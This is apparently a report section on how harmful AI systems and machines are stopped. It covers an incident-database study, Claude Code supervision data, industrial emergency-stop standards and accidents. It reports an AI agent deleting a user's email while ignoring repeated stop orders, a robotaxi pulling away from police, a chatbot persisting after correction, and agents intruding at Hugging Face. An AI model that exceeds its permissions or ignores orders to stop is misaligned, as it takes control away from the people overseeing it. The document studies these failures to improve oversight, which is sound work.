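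### Autonomous systems and stops

Systems with more autonomy were more likely to be stopped. Perez found that the system was stopped in 18% of the 883 incidents involving non-agentic tools, 23% of the 210 involving systems that assist a human decision, and 32% of the 120 involving agentic systems. After adjusting for the type of harm, he found that the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic tools.

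This result is compatible with the finding that agentic systems often lacked the technology for a stop, because a regulator can ground a whole fleet after a crash even if nothing on board could have prevented it. Driverless cars also tend to need permits, which regulators can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai's in 2021, whereas generating a fake video requires no permit. Perez says the evidence cannot show whether institutions are warier of autonomous machines or those machines are more dangerous. The result also rests on only about 38 stops of agentic systems, and the models' labels for how autonomous a system was matched less often than their labels for what had stopped it.

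Perez classed two of the 1,213 incidents as cases of a system resisting interruption. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it. In 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers after its operators first tried to correct it. Neither closely resembles the system in Russell's argument, which anticipates being switched off and acts to prevent it. But the May 2026 snapshot predates the intrusion at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July.

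### Testing the result

Like the crash files, the database leaves out many successes. The editors do accept near harms, but a successful stop is still less likely to make the news than a disaster. Suppose every unstopped harm reached the database but only one stopped system in ten did. There would then have been 2,410 stops, and the true share of systems that somebody stopped would be

2,410 ÷ (2,410 + 972) ≈ 71%

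instead of 20%. Those reporting rates are invented, and there is also a bias in the other direction, since nobody reports or stops a harm that nobody notices. But the 80% figure clearly cannot serve as an estimate of how often people fail to stop harmful AI in general. The count of 32 technical cutoffs is probably even less representative, because a cutoff that works instantly may leave no harm to report.

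The two models' agreement was modest. They gave the same answer about what stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but most incidents had no stop, so two coders who usually answered "no stop" would often agree by chance. Perez reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.46, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. This implies that the models would have agreed about 63% of the time by chance. On whether a stop was feasible, they agreed in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32.

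The finding that the system was not stopped in most incidents holds despite the models' disagreements. Among the 677 incidents that both models coded identically, 83% had no stop. When Perez resolved the contested cases the other way, the figure for all 1,213 rose to 86%. The split between 340 unused stops and 632 missing ones is much less certain, because it depends on the judgement the models disagreed on most.

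Two models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents on which they had agreed and changed the coding in five. He had picked harder and more serious cases, so we can't infer that a fifth of all the agreed codes are wrong. He registered his rules for resolving disagreements only after both models had finished and he had looked through their disagreements on 200 incidents. That gave him some room to choose rules that favored his argument. However, he says the preview informed the rules and not the findings, and his default for cases that no other rule settled went against his argument.

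The claim that the missing element is usually legal depends most on how deepfakes are coded. Perez told the models to code AI-generated content that spreads through platforms as a legal gap. He reasons that the main things missing are a duty to take such content down and a remedy that works across borders. But he also notes in his coding instructions that no technology can reliably screen the content before it spreads, which is a reason to call the gap technical.

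Perez tested this by reclassifying the 78 cases in which he had used the rule to settle a disagreement. The legal share fell from 80% to 77% when he counted them as unused stops, and to 68% when he counted them as technical gaps. However, the models had also applied the rule themselves, and both cited it in 249 of the 506 legal cases, according to his keyword search of their explanations. Leaving out those 249 would lower the legal share to 67%, and counting them as technical would lower it to 41%. So the claim that authority is usually what's missing is largely about deepfakes and depends on how they are classified.

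### The 340 unused stops

Perez's counts imply that a stop was available in 580 incidents and that somebody used it in 238 of them, or 41%. The roughly 340 incidents in which someone had a stop and didn't use it are not necessarily direct evidence that people are unwilling to stop harmful AI.

But "available" means only that some person or organisation could have flipped a switch or invoked a legal power. They may not have noticed the harm or traced it to the system, so the count does not distinguish operators who were unwilling to act from those who did not know they needed to. Some of the 340 were also included only because of the default for unclear cases. The 41% is partly circular, since any stop that happened was by definition available, while a coder had to imagine the stops that did not happen.

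The 340 cases also don't give an upper limit on how often people are unwilling to stop a harmful system. The 506 legal gaps probably include cases where companies knew their system was doing harm, could have switched it off and preferred not to. To measure willingness, we would need to know who could have switched the system off, when they learned of the harm and what they would have lost by stopping it.

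### Approving and interrupting a coding agent

Better evidence about individuals comes from people who supervise an AI agent in their daily work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. They can also interrupt it while it is working.

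People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, which would be quite different from automation complacency. A beginner who checks every action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while an experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something goes wrong.

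The figures fit this interpretation but don't establish it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may set harder tasks, which would require more interruptions however closely they watched. The experienced users are also unusual. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by its publication in February had averaged about five a day. People who found the agent hard to control may have given up long before that.

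Most interruptions seem to have been ordinary steering. In a sample of 500,000, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7% the user had already received enough help, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step personally. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and the published list leaves out the rarer groups. Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage, but frequent interrupting is not necessarily evidence that a person would stop an agent in an emergency.

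The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions, and on complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, 11% of these pauses were to get approval before acting. Stopping to ask helps only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so it gives no protection when the agent is confidently wrong.

Approval rates are even harder to interpret than interruptions. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. That rate doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a perfect supervisor would approve 99% of proposed actions if 99% were harmless. To judge the supervision, we would need to know how many of the harmful actions people approved, which the overall rate doesn't measure.

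Anthropic examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them. The share was 87% for the simplest tasks but 67% for highly complex ones, where approving every step is less practical. These are upper estimates, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, but that is about 8,000 actions that stopping the agent afterwards could not have undone.

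### An inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried to stop an agent that was deleting her email. The agent, OpenClaw, ran on a Mac mini and took instructions from her phone. Willison (2026) reproduces her posts and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier part of a conversation to make room for more. According to Yue, compaction dropped her instruction to wait, and the agent began deleting emails.

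At 6:00 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02, and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue wrote that she had to run to the Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* (2026) quotes a later message in which she told the agent that she couldn't get it to stop until she had killed all the processes on the machine.

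Yue was unusually well placed to stop this agent. She noticed the problem, knew its cause, owned the system and understood the technology, and she acted within minutes. But the control she could reach failed. In a record of only whether someone stopped the system, her case would count as a success, and the three orders that did nothing would not appear.

Yue may have had a working stop command throughout. PC Gamer (2026) quotes a reply on X saying that the single word "stop" would have aborted the task, and points out that she never sent that word by itself. Her longer messages apparently reached the agent as ordinary conversation. PC Gamer calls it odd that she didn't try the obvious command and raises the possibility that the episode never happened. The account rests on her own posts and screenshots. But people talking to an assistant that understands whole sentences have little reason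 to suspect that a shorter order would work better.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the agent had handled the test inbox well for weeks. This fairly describes complacency, which explains why she gave the agent access to her real inbox but not why her orders failed.

OpenClaw's developers changed the stop command almost immediately. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), a test version numbered 24 February, the day after Yue's post, added new phrases that abort a task, including "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", and allowed punctuation after them. The notes don't mention Yue, but the wording is so close to hers that the change was presumably a response. OpenClaw's *FAQ* now also includes "stop don't do anything".

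Each stop phrase still works only if it is the whole message. By default, any other message sent while the agent is working only guides it at its next step, so "stop deleting my tax emails" would probably reach the agent as advice. OpenClaw tells users to ask the agent to end commands already running in the background.

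## How is an emergency stop designed?

OpenClaw's users have to know the right words to stop it, whereas the operator of a factory machine should only have to hit a red button. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets the standard for that button in ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). ISO has had the standard under periodic review since October 2025, but the 2015 edition still applies.

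### What the button has to do

ISO 13850 requires an emergency stop to respond to a single human action, override the machine's other functions, and work at all times and in every operating mode. The stop must not interfere with other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire.

The stop stays in force until someone deliberately releases the button, typically by twisting it or pulling it out. Until then, no start command may have any effect on whatever the button stopped. Releasing the button must not start the machine either. If a worker hits the button because a colleague's sleeve is caught, the machine stays still even if someone at a distant control panel, unable to see them, presses start. It also stays still if someone releases the button too early, because restarting it requires a separate start command.

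ISO 13850 also requires that people be able to press the button without first weighing the effects of the stop. The designer has to consider those effects beforehand and make sure that the stop creates no new hazard and needs no further action. Some grinding machines, for example, hold the workpiece in place with a magnet. If the button cut the power to the magnet along with the motor, the workpiece could fly off, so the magnet has to stay on.

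This rule should make it easier to decide to press the button, but only for people who know about it. Operators can learn in training that the button is always safe to press, while a passer-by who has never heard of ISO 13850 may still wonder whether pressing it will make things worse.

On a large production line, each button may stop only one section, which ISO calls the button's *span of control*. A worker who hits the nearest button may not stop the conveyor that is pulling on a colleague, unless the designer has made clear what each button stops.

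ISO treats the emergency stop as a backup. Manufacturers may not substitute it for guards, and it does not count as protection against a machine starting unexpectedly, which is how many of the maintenance workers in Layne's records died. Locking off the power would protect a worker inside a robot's enclosure, but anyone could release an emergency stop button while she was in there. The standard also exempts hand-held machines and machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

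### Cutting the power

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a machine, but not always the fastest. A heavy grinding wheel may spin for minutes after its motor loses power, whereas the motor could brake it in seconds if the power stayed on. IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop. IEC (2026) lists the 2016 edition, with a 2021 amendment, as current.

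| Stop category | What happens | A machine it suits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | A small conveyor that friction halts almost at once |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and then the power goes off | A heavy grinding wheel or a fast robot arm |
| 2 | The machine brakes under power, and the power stays on | A machine tool that has to hold its position between cuts |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or category 1. A category 2 stop leaves the motor powered, so a fault in the controls could set it moving again. Category 2 is therefore suitable for ordinary pauses but not when someone's hand has to be freed from the machine.

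A category 1 stop can fail if the controls don't brake the machine properly, so designers often add a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay whether or not the braking has worked.

### How far away is safe

Even with good brakes, a machine takes time to stop, and a person can keep moving towards it in the meantime. Many factories surround a dangerous machine with a light curtain, a set of beams that triggers a stop when someone breaks one. *From theory to safe implementation*, by SICK, which makes these sensors, explains that the curtain has to be far enough away that operators cannot reach the hazard before it is under control.

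ISO 13855 is the standard for calculating this distance. The 2010 edition gave the general formula

S = K × T + C

where *S* is the minimum distance, *K* is the speed at which the person approaches, *T* is the total time from the breaking of the beam until the machine stops, and *C* is an allowance for how far the person can reach past the beams before breaking one.

For someone walking, *K* is 1,600 millimetres per second. If the machine stops in half a second, the first term is

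1,600 × 0.5 = 800 mm

Where a person could put a whole arm between the beams, the 2010 edition set *C* at 850 mm. The curtain would then have to stand at least 1,650 mm from the danger. A slower stop pushes it further out:

| Total stopping time | K × T | Distance with an 850 mm allowance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 seconds | 320 mm | 1,170 mm |
| 0.5 seconds | 800 mm | 1,650 mm |
| 1 second | 1,600 mm | 2,450 mm |
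| 2 seconds | 3,200 mm | 4,050 mm |

Each extra tenth of a second of stopping time adds 160 mm to the distance needed between the light curtain and the machine. If the brakes wear until the machine needs 0.7 seconds to stop and nobody moves the curtain back, a person walking in could reach the moving parts 0.2 seconds before they stop. A factory that doesn't have four metres of free space around a slow machine will need better brakes or a solid guard.

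ISO replaced the 2010 edition in November 2024. According to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, the formula is now

S = (K × T) + DDS + Z

Controls, Drives & Automation, a trade magazine, explains that DDS replaces *C* and covers reaching over, through and under the beams. *Z* stands for further supplements that some installations need. The first term has the same form, so the 800 mm in the example still holds, but the reach allowance must be calculated under the new rules.

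Pilz adds that the calculation must now include any movement of the danger point relative to the person after the beam breaks. If a robot arm kept swinging towards someone at 1,000 mm per second for the full half-second, the curtain would have to be 500 mm farther away.

The formula in BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the British edition, does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine. A person running at 4,000 mm per second would cover the 800 mm in 0.2 seconds, well before the machine had stopped. The distances also do not protect people from parts that the machine throws out.

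The same calculation shows why a button cannot replace a guard. Suppose there is no light curtain, and a bystander takes two seconds to notice someone walking towards a machine and hit the button. The machine takes another half-second to stop, and in those 2.5 seconds the person could walk four metres.

### Stops that do not wait for a decision

An emergency stop button works only if somebody decides to press it. Designers can avoid relying on that decision by making the machine run only while a certain condition is met.

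An emergency stop circuit usually carries a current as long as the machine is allowed to run, and pressing the button interrupts it. A cut wire, a loose connection or a power failure also interrupts it, so those faults stop the machine too. If the button instead sent a current to trigger the stop, a broken wire could go unnoticed until someone pressed the button in an emergency and nothing happened. Escalator brakes follow the same principle. An electromagnet holds the brake open against a spring, and when the current fails, the spring applies the brake.

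According to Perez, a loss of power or signal in a chemical plant commonly drives the process towards its safe state, although the relevant standard doesn't require this. He also describes an early version that needed no electricity, in which Victorian railwaymen clipped small explosive charges to the track to warn approaching trains. Under the Metropolitan Railway's rules of 1898, a driver who set one off had to stop, then proceed cautiously, and treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

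A fail-safe design can reveal an attack. In 2017 investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant. The attackers had built it to reprogram the controllers, which were meant to shut the plant down in an emergency. The attack was discovered only because the controllers entered a failed-safe state and shut the plant down.

However, these circuits respond only to conditions their designers anticipated. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, alarms warned the control room of high pressure, but the response depended on the operators interpreting them correctly. They blamed a familiar problem with condensate, which they believed was mostly water. The real cause was liquid methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers.

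A *dead man's control* lets a machine run only while the operator keeps the control engaged. A train driver, for example, has to keep a handle or pedal in position, and the brakes come on if he releases it. This protects passengers when the driver faints or falls from his seat, but it can fail if an unconscious driver's weight holds the control in place. In January 2003 a driver had a heart attack at the controls of a train near Waterfall, south of Sydney. A public inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had probably kept the pedal down. The train took a bend at about twice the permitted speed and derailed, killing him and six passengers. A guard on board had an emergency brake but did not use it in time.

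A *vigilance device* uses a light or buzzer to prompt a driver who hasn't touched the controls for a while to press a button, and it applies the brakes if he doesn't respond. This would detect a driver slumped over a pedal, but only after a delay. A train at 100 km/h covers almost 1.7 kilometres in a minute, so a long interval between checks leaves time for an accident. A short interval irritates the driver and encourages him to press the button without thinking. A response also shows only that he is awake. Ford's monitoring system had a similar weakness when it counted quick glances at the road as attention.

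To teach an industrial robot a movement, a technician may have to stand inside the enclosure while the arm moves. A simple dead man's switch would stop the arm if she let go, but a frightened person may clench her hand instead, which would keep the arm moving.

The *three-position enabling switch* deals with both reactions. The robot can move only while the technician holds the switch lightly in its middle position, and it stops if she lets go or squeezes harder. Relaxing her grip back to the middle doesn't restart it, because she has to release the switch completely and press it again. An untrained reaction is therefore enough to stop the robot, and the technician doesn't have to find a button or even realise that she is making a decision. This matters because the disaster victims Leach studied froze when they had no ready response to an unfamiliar danger.

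Robots also move slowly in this mode, typically at no more than 250 mm per second. If the operator and the robot together take half a second to react, the arm travels at most 125 mm before it stops.

The switch still depends on the technician sensing danger. If the arm approaches from behind while she is watching something else, her grip won't change. The switch also doesn't protect a second person in the enclosure, who needs his own. Someone could also tape it in the middle position to save effort.

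All these controls cause needless stops when a hand tires or a wire comes loose. These stops are acceptable where an attentive operator has to be present anyway. The controls would not work for an escalator, which has no operator and carries people who do nothing to show that they are paying attention.

### When stopping is dangerous

Some machines are more dangerous just after they stop than while they are running. One example is a tank in which two chemicals react and give off heat. A pump feeds in the chemicals, a stirrer mixes them, and cold water flows around the tank. A button that cut all the power would stop the feed, but also the stirrer and the cooling water. The chemicals already in the tank would keep reacting and could get hotter until the pressure burst it.

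A safe shutdown would close the feed first and leave the stirring and cooling on. If the temperature still rose, the system might add a substance that slows the reaction or release the pressure through a treatment unit. It would turn off the stirrer and cooling pumps last, once the tank was cool. ISO 13850 allows an emergency stop to start a predetermined sequence, so a single press can still trigger all of these steps.

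Perez describes how plants use several layers of protection, beginning with an operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic system of sensors, control logic and valves shuts the plant down when a measurement crosses a set limit. Relief valves and physical containment are there in case the automatic system fails too. Under American law, a court that halts work because of imminent danger cannot bar the people needed to shut the operation down in a safe and orderly way.

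The best place to stop a moving vehicle may be some distance ahead. If a passenger on a modern British train pulls the alarm between stations, the brakes don't come on automatically, so the driver can continue to the next platform. It is much easier to evacuate people from a platform than from a tunnel.

But passengers may not know this. In 2013, an electrical fault in a motor filled a carriage with smoke at Holland Park on the London Underground, and passengers pulled the alarm. They saw little or no response and could not open the doors, so about 13 of them, including children, climbed out of the ends of the carriages onto the track. In a similar incident at Clapham Common in 2023, around 100 of an estimated 500 passengers got themselves off the train. Perez points out that the alarms worked as designed both times, but nobody told the passengers that staff had received the alarms. An automatic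 acknowledgement might have kept some of them on board.

An aircraft in flight cannot reach a safe state by stopping. The FAA's order grounding the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 took effect immediately, but it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. Aircraft designers duplicate the systems that flight depends on, so that a crew can shut down a burning engine and fly on with the other. Disabling one faulty system may still leave the aircraft in danger, as the Ethiopian Airlines crew discovered. The FAA lifted the grounding order in November 2020, but each aircraft needed specified repairs before it could fly again. This resembles the rule that resetting an emergency stop must not restart the machine.

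To define a safe state, designers have to ask what could still cause harm after the machine stops, such as heat, pressure, a raised load or a slope. They also have to know what will control each hazard, whether that safeguard needs power, and how long it will last. They can then describe the safe state as conditions someone can check, rather than just as "off". For the tank, these might be a closed feed valve, a temperature below a certain limit and falling pressure.

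A safe state that depends on something still running can fail, as happened with a runaway train in Quebec in 2013. On the evening of 5 July, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He applied too few hand brakes to hold the train by themselves, so it also relied on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept pressurised. Later that night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, following the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air pressure fell and the brakes gradually weakened. Just before one in the morning, the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of the town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

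The train had been standing for hours, and the firefighters had good reason to shut down a burning locomotive. Hand brakes hold without power, and setting enough of them would have kept the train in place. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing unattended trains.

### Rescue and misuse

Designers also have to decide how easy the stop should be to find and use. An easier stop means fewer missed stops but more needless ones, a tradeoff Toyota made with its three-second start button. Industrial designers can fit a shroud, a raised collar that keeps a passing elbow from pushing the button but barely hinders anyone who means to press it.

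To discourage pranks, which a shroud won't do, Washington's transit authority didn't publicise its escalator stop buttons until clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. Perez quotes a March 1989 Washington Post report on the decision to put up signs.

The officials had good reason to worry about pranks, but keeping the buttons obscure probably hindered rescuers more than pranksters. A prankster has time to look for a button and can tell his friends where it is, whereas someone whose companion is being strangled has to find it within seconds, perhaps for the first time. The City of Cambridge advises riders to note where the buttons are as they approach an escalator, but few are likely to do so on every journey.

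A bystander can stop an escalator when someone falls, as a later case in Washington shows. In 2018 a man in a wheelchair fell backwards down a rising escalator at Columbia Heights station. The Washington Metrorail Safety Commission's *Adoption of WMATA Final Report E18438* (2019) recounts that the escalator dragged him up from the bottom until another customer pressed the emergency stop. He died. In another case, described in the Commission's *Rhode Island Ave B04 Escalator Inspection* (2026), the station manager shut the escalators down about 57 seconds after a fall. At half a metre per second, a common escalator speed, the steps would have moved more than 28 metres in that time.

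Misuse is also a problem. KETR's *Man On Train Misses His Stop, So He Pulls Emergency Release* (2015) describes a passenger on the Washington subway who pulled the emergency release just after his train had left the station, pried the doors open and ran off with his child. Together with an earlier malfunction, this caused long delays. The British rail operator Greater Anglia counted 219 malicious uses of passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, an average of about 19 minutes each. British railways have long tried to deter misuse with fines, and in 1933 the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use.

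Whether signs are worth having depends on how many more rescues and pranks they lead to, and on how much harm the rescues prevent and the pranks cause. Suppose that an escalator network has 20 entrapments a year, and that riders press the button in five of them without signs and in 15 with signs. Suppose also that the signs raise the number of pranks from 50 to 500, and that one prank in 100 hurts someone. The signs then lead to ten more rescues and 4.5 more injuries a year. If most of the injuries are bruises and the entrapments can sever a limb or kill, the signs are clearly worth having. If one prank in 20 hurt someone, there would be 22.5 more injuries, and the choice would be harder. These figures are invented, but a transit authority could collect real ones from its own incident reports.

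Designers can also make needless stops less harmful. The same Washington Post report describes a "glide stop", which Metro used for non-emergency stops. It stopped the steps gently, within 60 inches (about 1.5 metres), so that riders kept their balance. If the red button had worked the same way, pranks would have injured fewer people, and officials would have had less reason to keep the button obscure. But a person whose scarf was caught at the bottom could have been pulled in up to 1.5 metres further.

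## How are shutdown systems tested, and why do tested ones still fail?

People notice faults in a machine's working parts because they use those parts every day, but a safety device sits idle nearly all the time, so it can be broken for months before anyone finds out. Some faults are easy to notice. A broken wire in a well-designed stop circuit halts the machine, so somebody soon finds it. But a shutdown valve that has stood open for years can rust in place, and the plant will run normally until someone needs the valve to close.

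Engineers look for these hidden faults with *proof tests*, in which they periodically make the device do its job. They rate the device by its *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that it fails when it is needed.

### How often an idle device is broken

Suppose a device develops hidden, dangerous faults at a rate of λ per hour. Technicians test it every *T* hours and immediately repair any fault they find. If λ × *T* is small, it is roughly the chance that a fault appears between one test and the next. The fault could appear at any point in that interval, so on average it appears halfway through and leaves the device broken for the remaining *T* ÷ 2 hours. The average share of the time that the device is broken is therefore

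(λ × T) × (T ÷ 2) ÷ T = λ × T ÷ 2

If an emergency is equally likely at any moment, this is also the average probability of failure on demand. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give both interpretations. With two faults per million hours and a yearly test (8,760 hours), the result is

0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.009

or about one failure in every 114 emergencies. The risk is almost zero just after a test and climbs to about 0.018 just before the next.

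*Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, limits this formula to devices that are needed at most once a year and at most twice as often as they are tested. It also assumes that repairs take little time compared with the time between tests.

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, sorts such devices into four safety integrity levels. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) lists the bands:

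| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Factor by which it reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

The device in the example only just falls in the band for level 2. Testing it every two years would put it in level 1, and testing it monthly would put it in level 3. (The standard also has requirements for design, so frequent testing doesn't earn a higher level by itself.)

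A plant can't easily check the fault rate it has assumed. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate that a device with about this rate would pass about 56 yearly tests before it failed one. A site with 25 such devices would find a fault about every two years. The owner of a single valve therefore has to rely on figures from the manufacturer or from other plants, where people may maintain their valves better or worse.

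### Faults that the test misses

The formula also assumes that each test finds every fault. Yokogawa's *Effects on PFDavg* (2021), published by a maker of control equipment, gives a version for tests that don't. A fault that the test cannot reveal stays in the device until someone replaces it, so the relevant period is the device's whole service life. If the yearly test finds 90% of faults and the device stays in service for 15 years (131,400 hours), the average probability of failure is

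(0.9 × 0.000002 × 8,760 ÷ 2) + (0.1 × 0.000002 × 131,400 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.008 + 0.013 = 0.021

The test misses a tenth of the faults. These add more risk than the rest combined, and the device drops to level 1. In the trade article *Safety*, Merten (2025) warns that engineers often misunderstand or overlook this factor.

In 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a processing unit during a startup, and an explosion killed 15 workers. An alarm on a drum in the relief system should have warned of a high liquid level, but it did not sound. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) reports that technicians had tested the alarm every six months, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The float was defective and probably could not rise properly by itself, but pushing it up with the rod hid the defect. The manufacturer's test, which involved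 raising the liquid in the chamber, would have checked whether the float responded to liquid.

### Two devices that fail together

A second device seems an obvious remedy. At a time *t* after a test, each device is broken with a probability of about λ × *t*. If their faults are independent, both are broken with a probability of (λ × *t*)², and averaging this over the interval gives

(λ × T)² ÷ 3 = 0.0175² ÷ 3 ≈ 0.0001

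That would be about 86 times better than one device. But identical devices share a design, a maintenance crew and often the same dust. A *common-cause failure* is one in which a single cause disables both. If 10% of faults strike both devices at once, those faults behave like faults in a single device, and the probability becomes

(0.1 × 0.0088) + (0.9² × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0009 + 0.0001 = 0.001

The second device now reduces the risk of failure only about ninefold, and shared faults account for roughly nine-tenths of the risk that remains. A third identical device would do little about them. Engineers usually set the 10% by judgement, yet it affects the result more than almost anything else in the calculation.

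The reactor at Unit 1 of the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey had two circuit breakers in series. Opening either one would cut the power that held the control rods out of the core, so the rods would drop in and shut the reactor down. On 25 February 1983, during a startup, the water in a steam generator fell too low and the protection system signalled for a shutdown, but neither breaker opened. The operators shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Licensee Event Report* (1983).

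The same thing had happened three days earlier. An operator saw the water level falling and shut the reactor down about three seconds after the breakers had failed to open. The operator acted so quickly that nobody realised the automatic system had failed, and the plant restarted the reactor with both breakers defective. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, says that the plant's staff discovered the failure only on 26 February, when they rechecked a computer printout after questions from the NRC.

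A latch in each breaker had stuck instead of releasing when the signal arrived. Dircks lists several possible causes, including dirt, wear, missing lubrication and corrosion from the wrong lubricant. The plant had no maintenance procedure for the breakers and had done no preventive maintenance since installing them. When technicians did service them in January, the work order described the job as not safety-related. Both breakers had the same design and had been equally neglected, so it isn't surprising that both stuck.

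One breaker at the plant's other reactor had already failed in a test in August 1982, and one had failed to open during a real shutdown on 6 January. When only one breaker fails, the other still works, so it is easy to treat the failure as a routine repair, even though it may be evidence that the other breaker could fail too.

Technicians had tested the automatic mechanism of each breaker every two months, and both breakers had worked properly on 20 February, two days before the first failure. Dircks concluded that the tests were ineffective at detecting this kind of fault. A worn latch may stick once and release the next time, so a pass shows only that it released during that test. Measuring the force needed to trip a breaker can reveal more. The manufacturer's limit was 31 ounces, and one of the Salem breakers needed 38.

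The testing may have contributed to the wear. Staff also exercised the breakers every week through a second mechanism, and Dircks lists more frequent use than the designers intended among the possible causes. The NRC rejected the plant's proposal to keep the weekly exercise and settled on a monthly one. The λ × *T* ÷ 2 formula treats the fault rate as fixed, so more frequent testing always helps in the formula, but the rate rises if testing wears out the device.

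The manual control at Salem worked because it also operated that second mechanism, a separate coil in each breaker that the automatic signal did not reach. According to the NRC's *Issue 75*, the agency afterwards required plants with this type of reactor to connect the automatic signal to both mechanisms. It also required all plants to test the mechanisms separately, and to test equipment after maintenance before relying on it. Two different mechanisms are less likely to share a fault than two identical ones, but both of these still have to open the same breaker.

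### Why people get little credit

Engineers usually don't count on operators for much, even though operators at Salem succeeded both times the machinery failed. When engineers add up a plant's layers of protection, they commonly assume that an operator will fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten. Even that rate depends on a clear alarm, a simple response that the operator has practised, and enough time to carry it out. For offshore drilling, the Chemical Safety Board says it is difficult to expect people to fail less often than once in 100 times.

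The credit is low partly because an operator has to notice the alarm, interpret it and choose the right response, often while other alarms are sounding. At DuPont's La Porte plant, for example, operators saw the high-pressure alarms but attributed them to a familiar problem. A second alarm may not help much either, because an operator who has misunderstood the first will probably misunderstand the next, which makes the operator a common cause of failure for both.

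Another reason is that nobody can easily prove that people do better. To be 95% confident that an operator fails less than one time in ten, a plant would need 29 successful drills in a row, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. To show a failure rate below one in 100, it would need 299. Salem's two successes are compatible with a very high failure rate.

The person's failure rate then sets a limit on the whole system. If an operator who fails one time in ten has to trigger the device from the first example, the chance that the shutdown fails is

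1 − (0.9 × 0.991) ≈ 0.11

Replacing the device with a perfect one would reduce this only to 0.10, so a company that spends its whole budget on a better valve would be improving a part that already works.

Giving operators less to decide can help more. Under Salem's original procedure, operators were to shut the reactor down manually once they saw that power was still high or the rods had not moved. The NRC had the plant change this so that operators would act as soon as the panel showed an automatic shutdown signal, without first assessing the state of the reactor. The NRC accepted that this would sometimes cause needless shutdowns.

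The operators at Salem also had some time. Dircks cites an analysis of the worst case, in which the reactor loses all the water feeding its steam generators and does not shut down. It found that the pressure would stay within design limits if the turbine stopped within about a minute and a half. But the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #106* argues that the failure could have caused a very serious accident if the reactor had been at full power. The NRC fined the plant's owners $850,000, its largest fine at the time.

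### The blowout preventer on the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas surged up the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. The well had a blowout preventer on the seabed, a stack of valves and rams for sealing it. One pair of rams had blades that could cut through the drill pipe and close the well. An automatic "deadman" system was supposed to trigger these blades if an explosion cut the rig's connections to the preventer.

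The deadman had two control units, called the blue and yellow pods, and either could trigger the blades. The Chemical Safety Board found wiring faults in both. In the blue pod, the fault had drained a battery, which left the pod useless. In the yellow pod, a critical valve had two coils that should have pulled together but were wired to pull against each other. With both coils powered, the valve would have stayed shut. It apparently opened only because another dead battery had disabled one coil.

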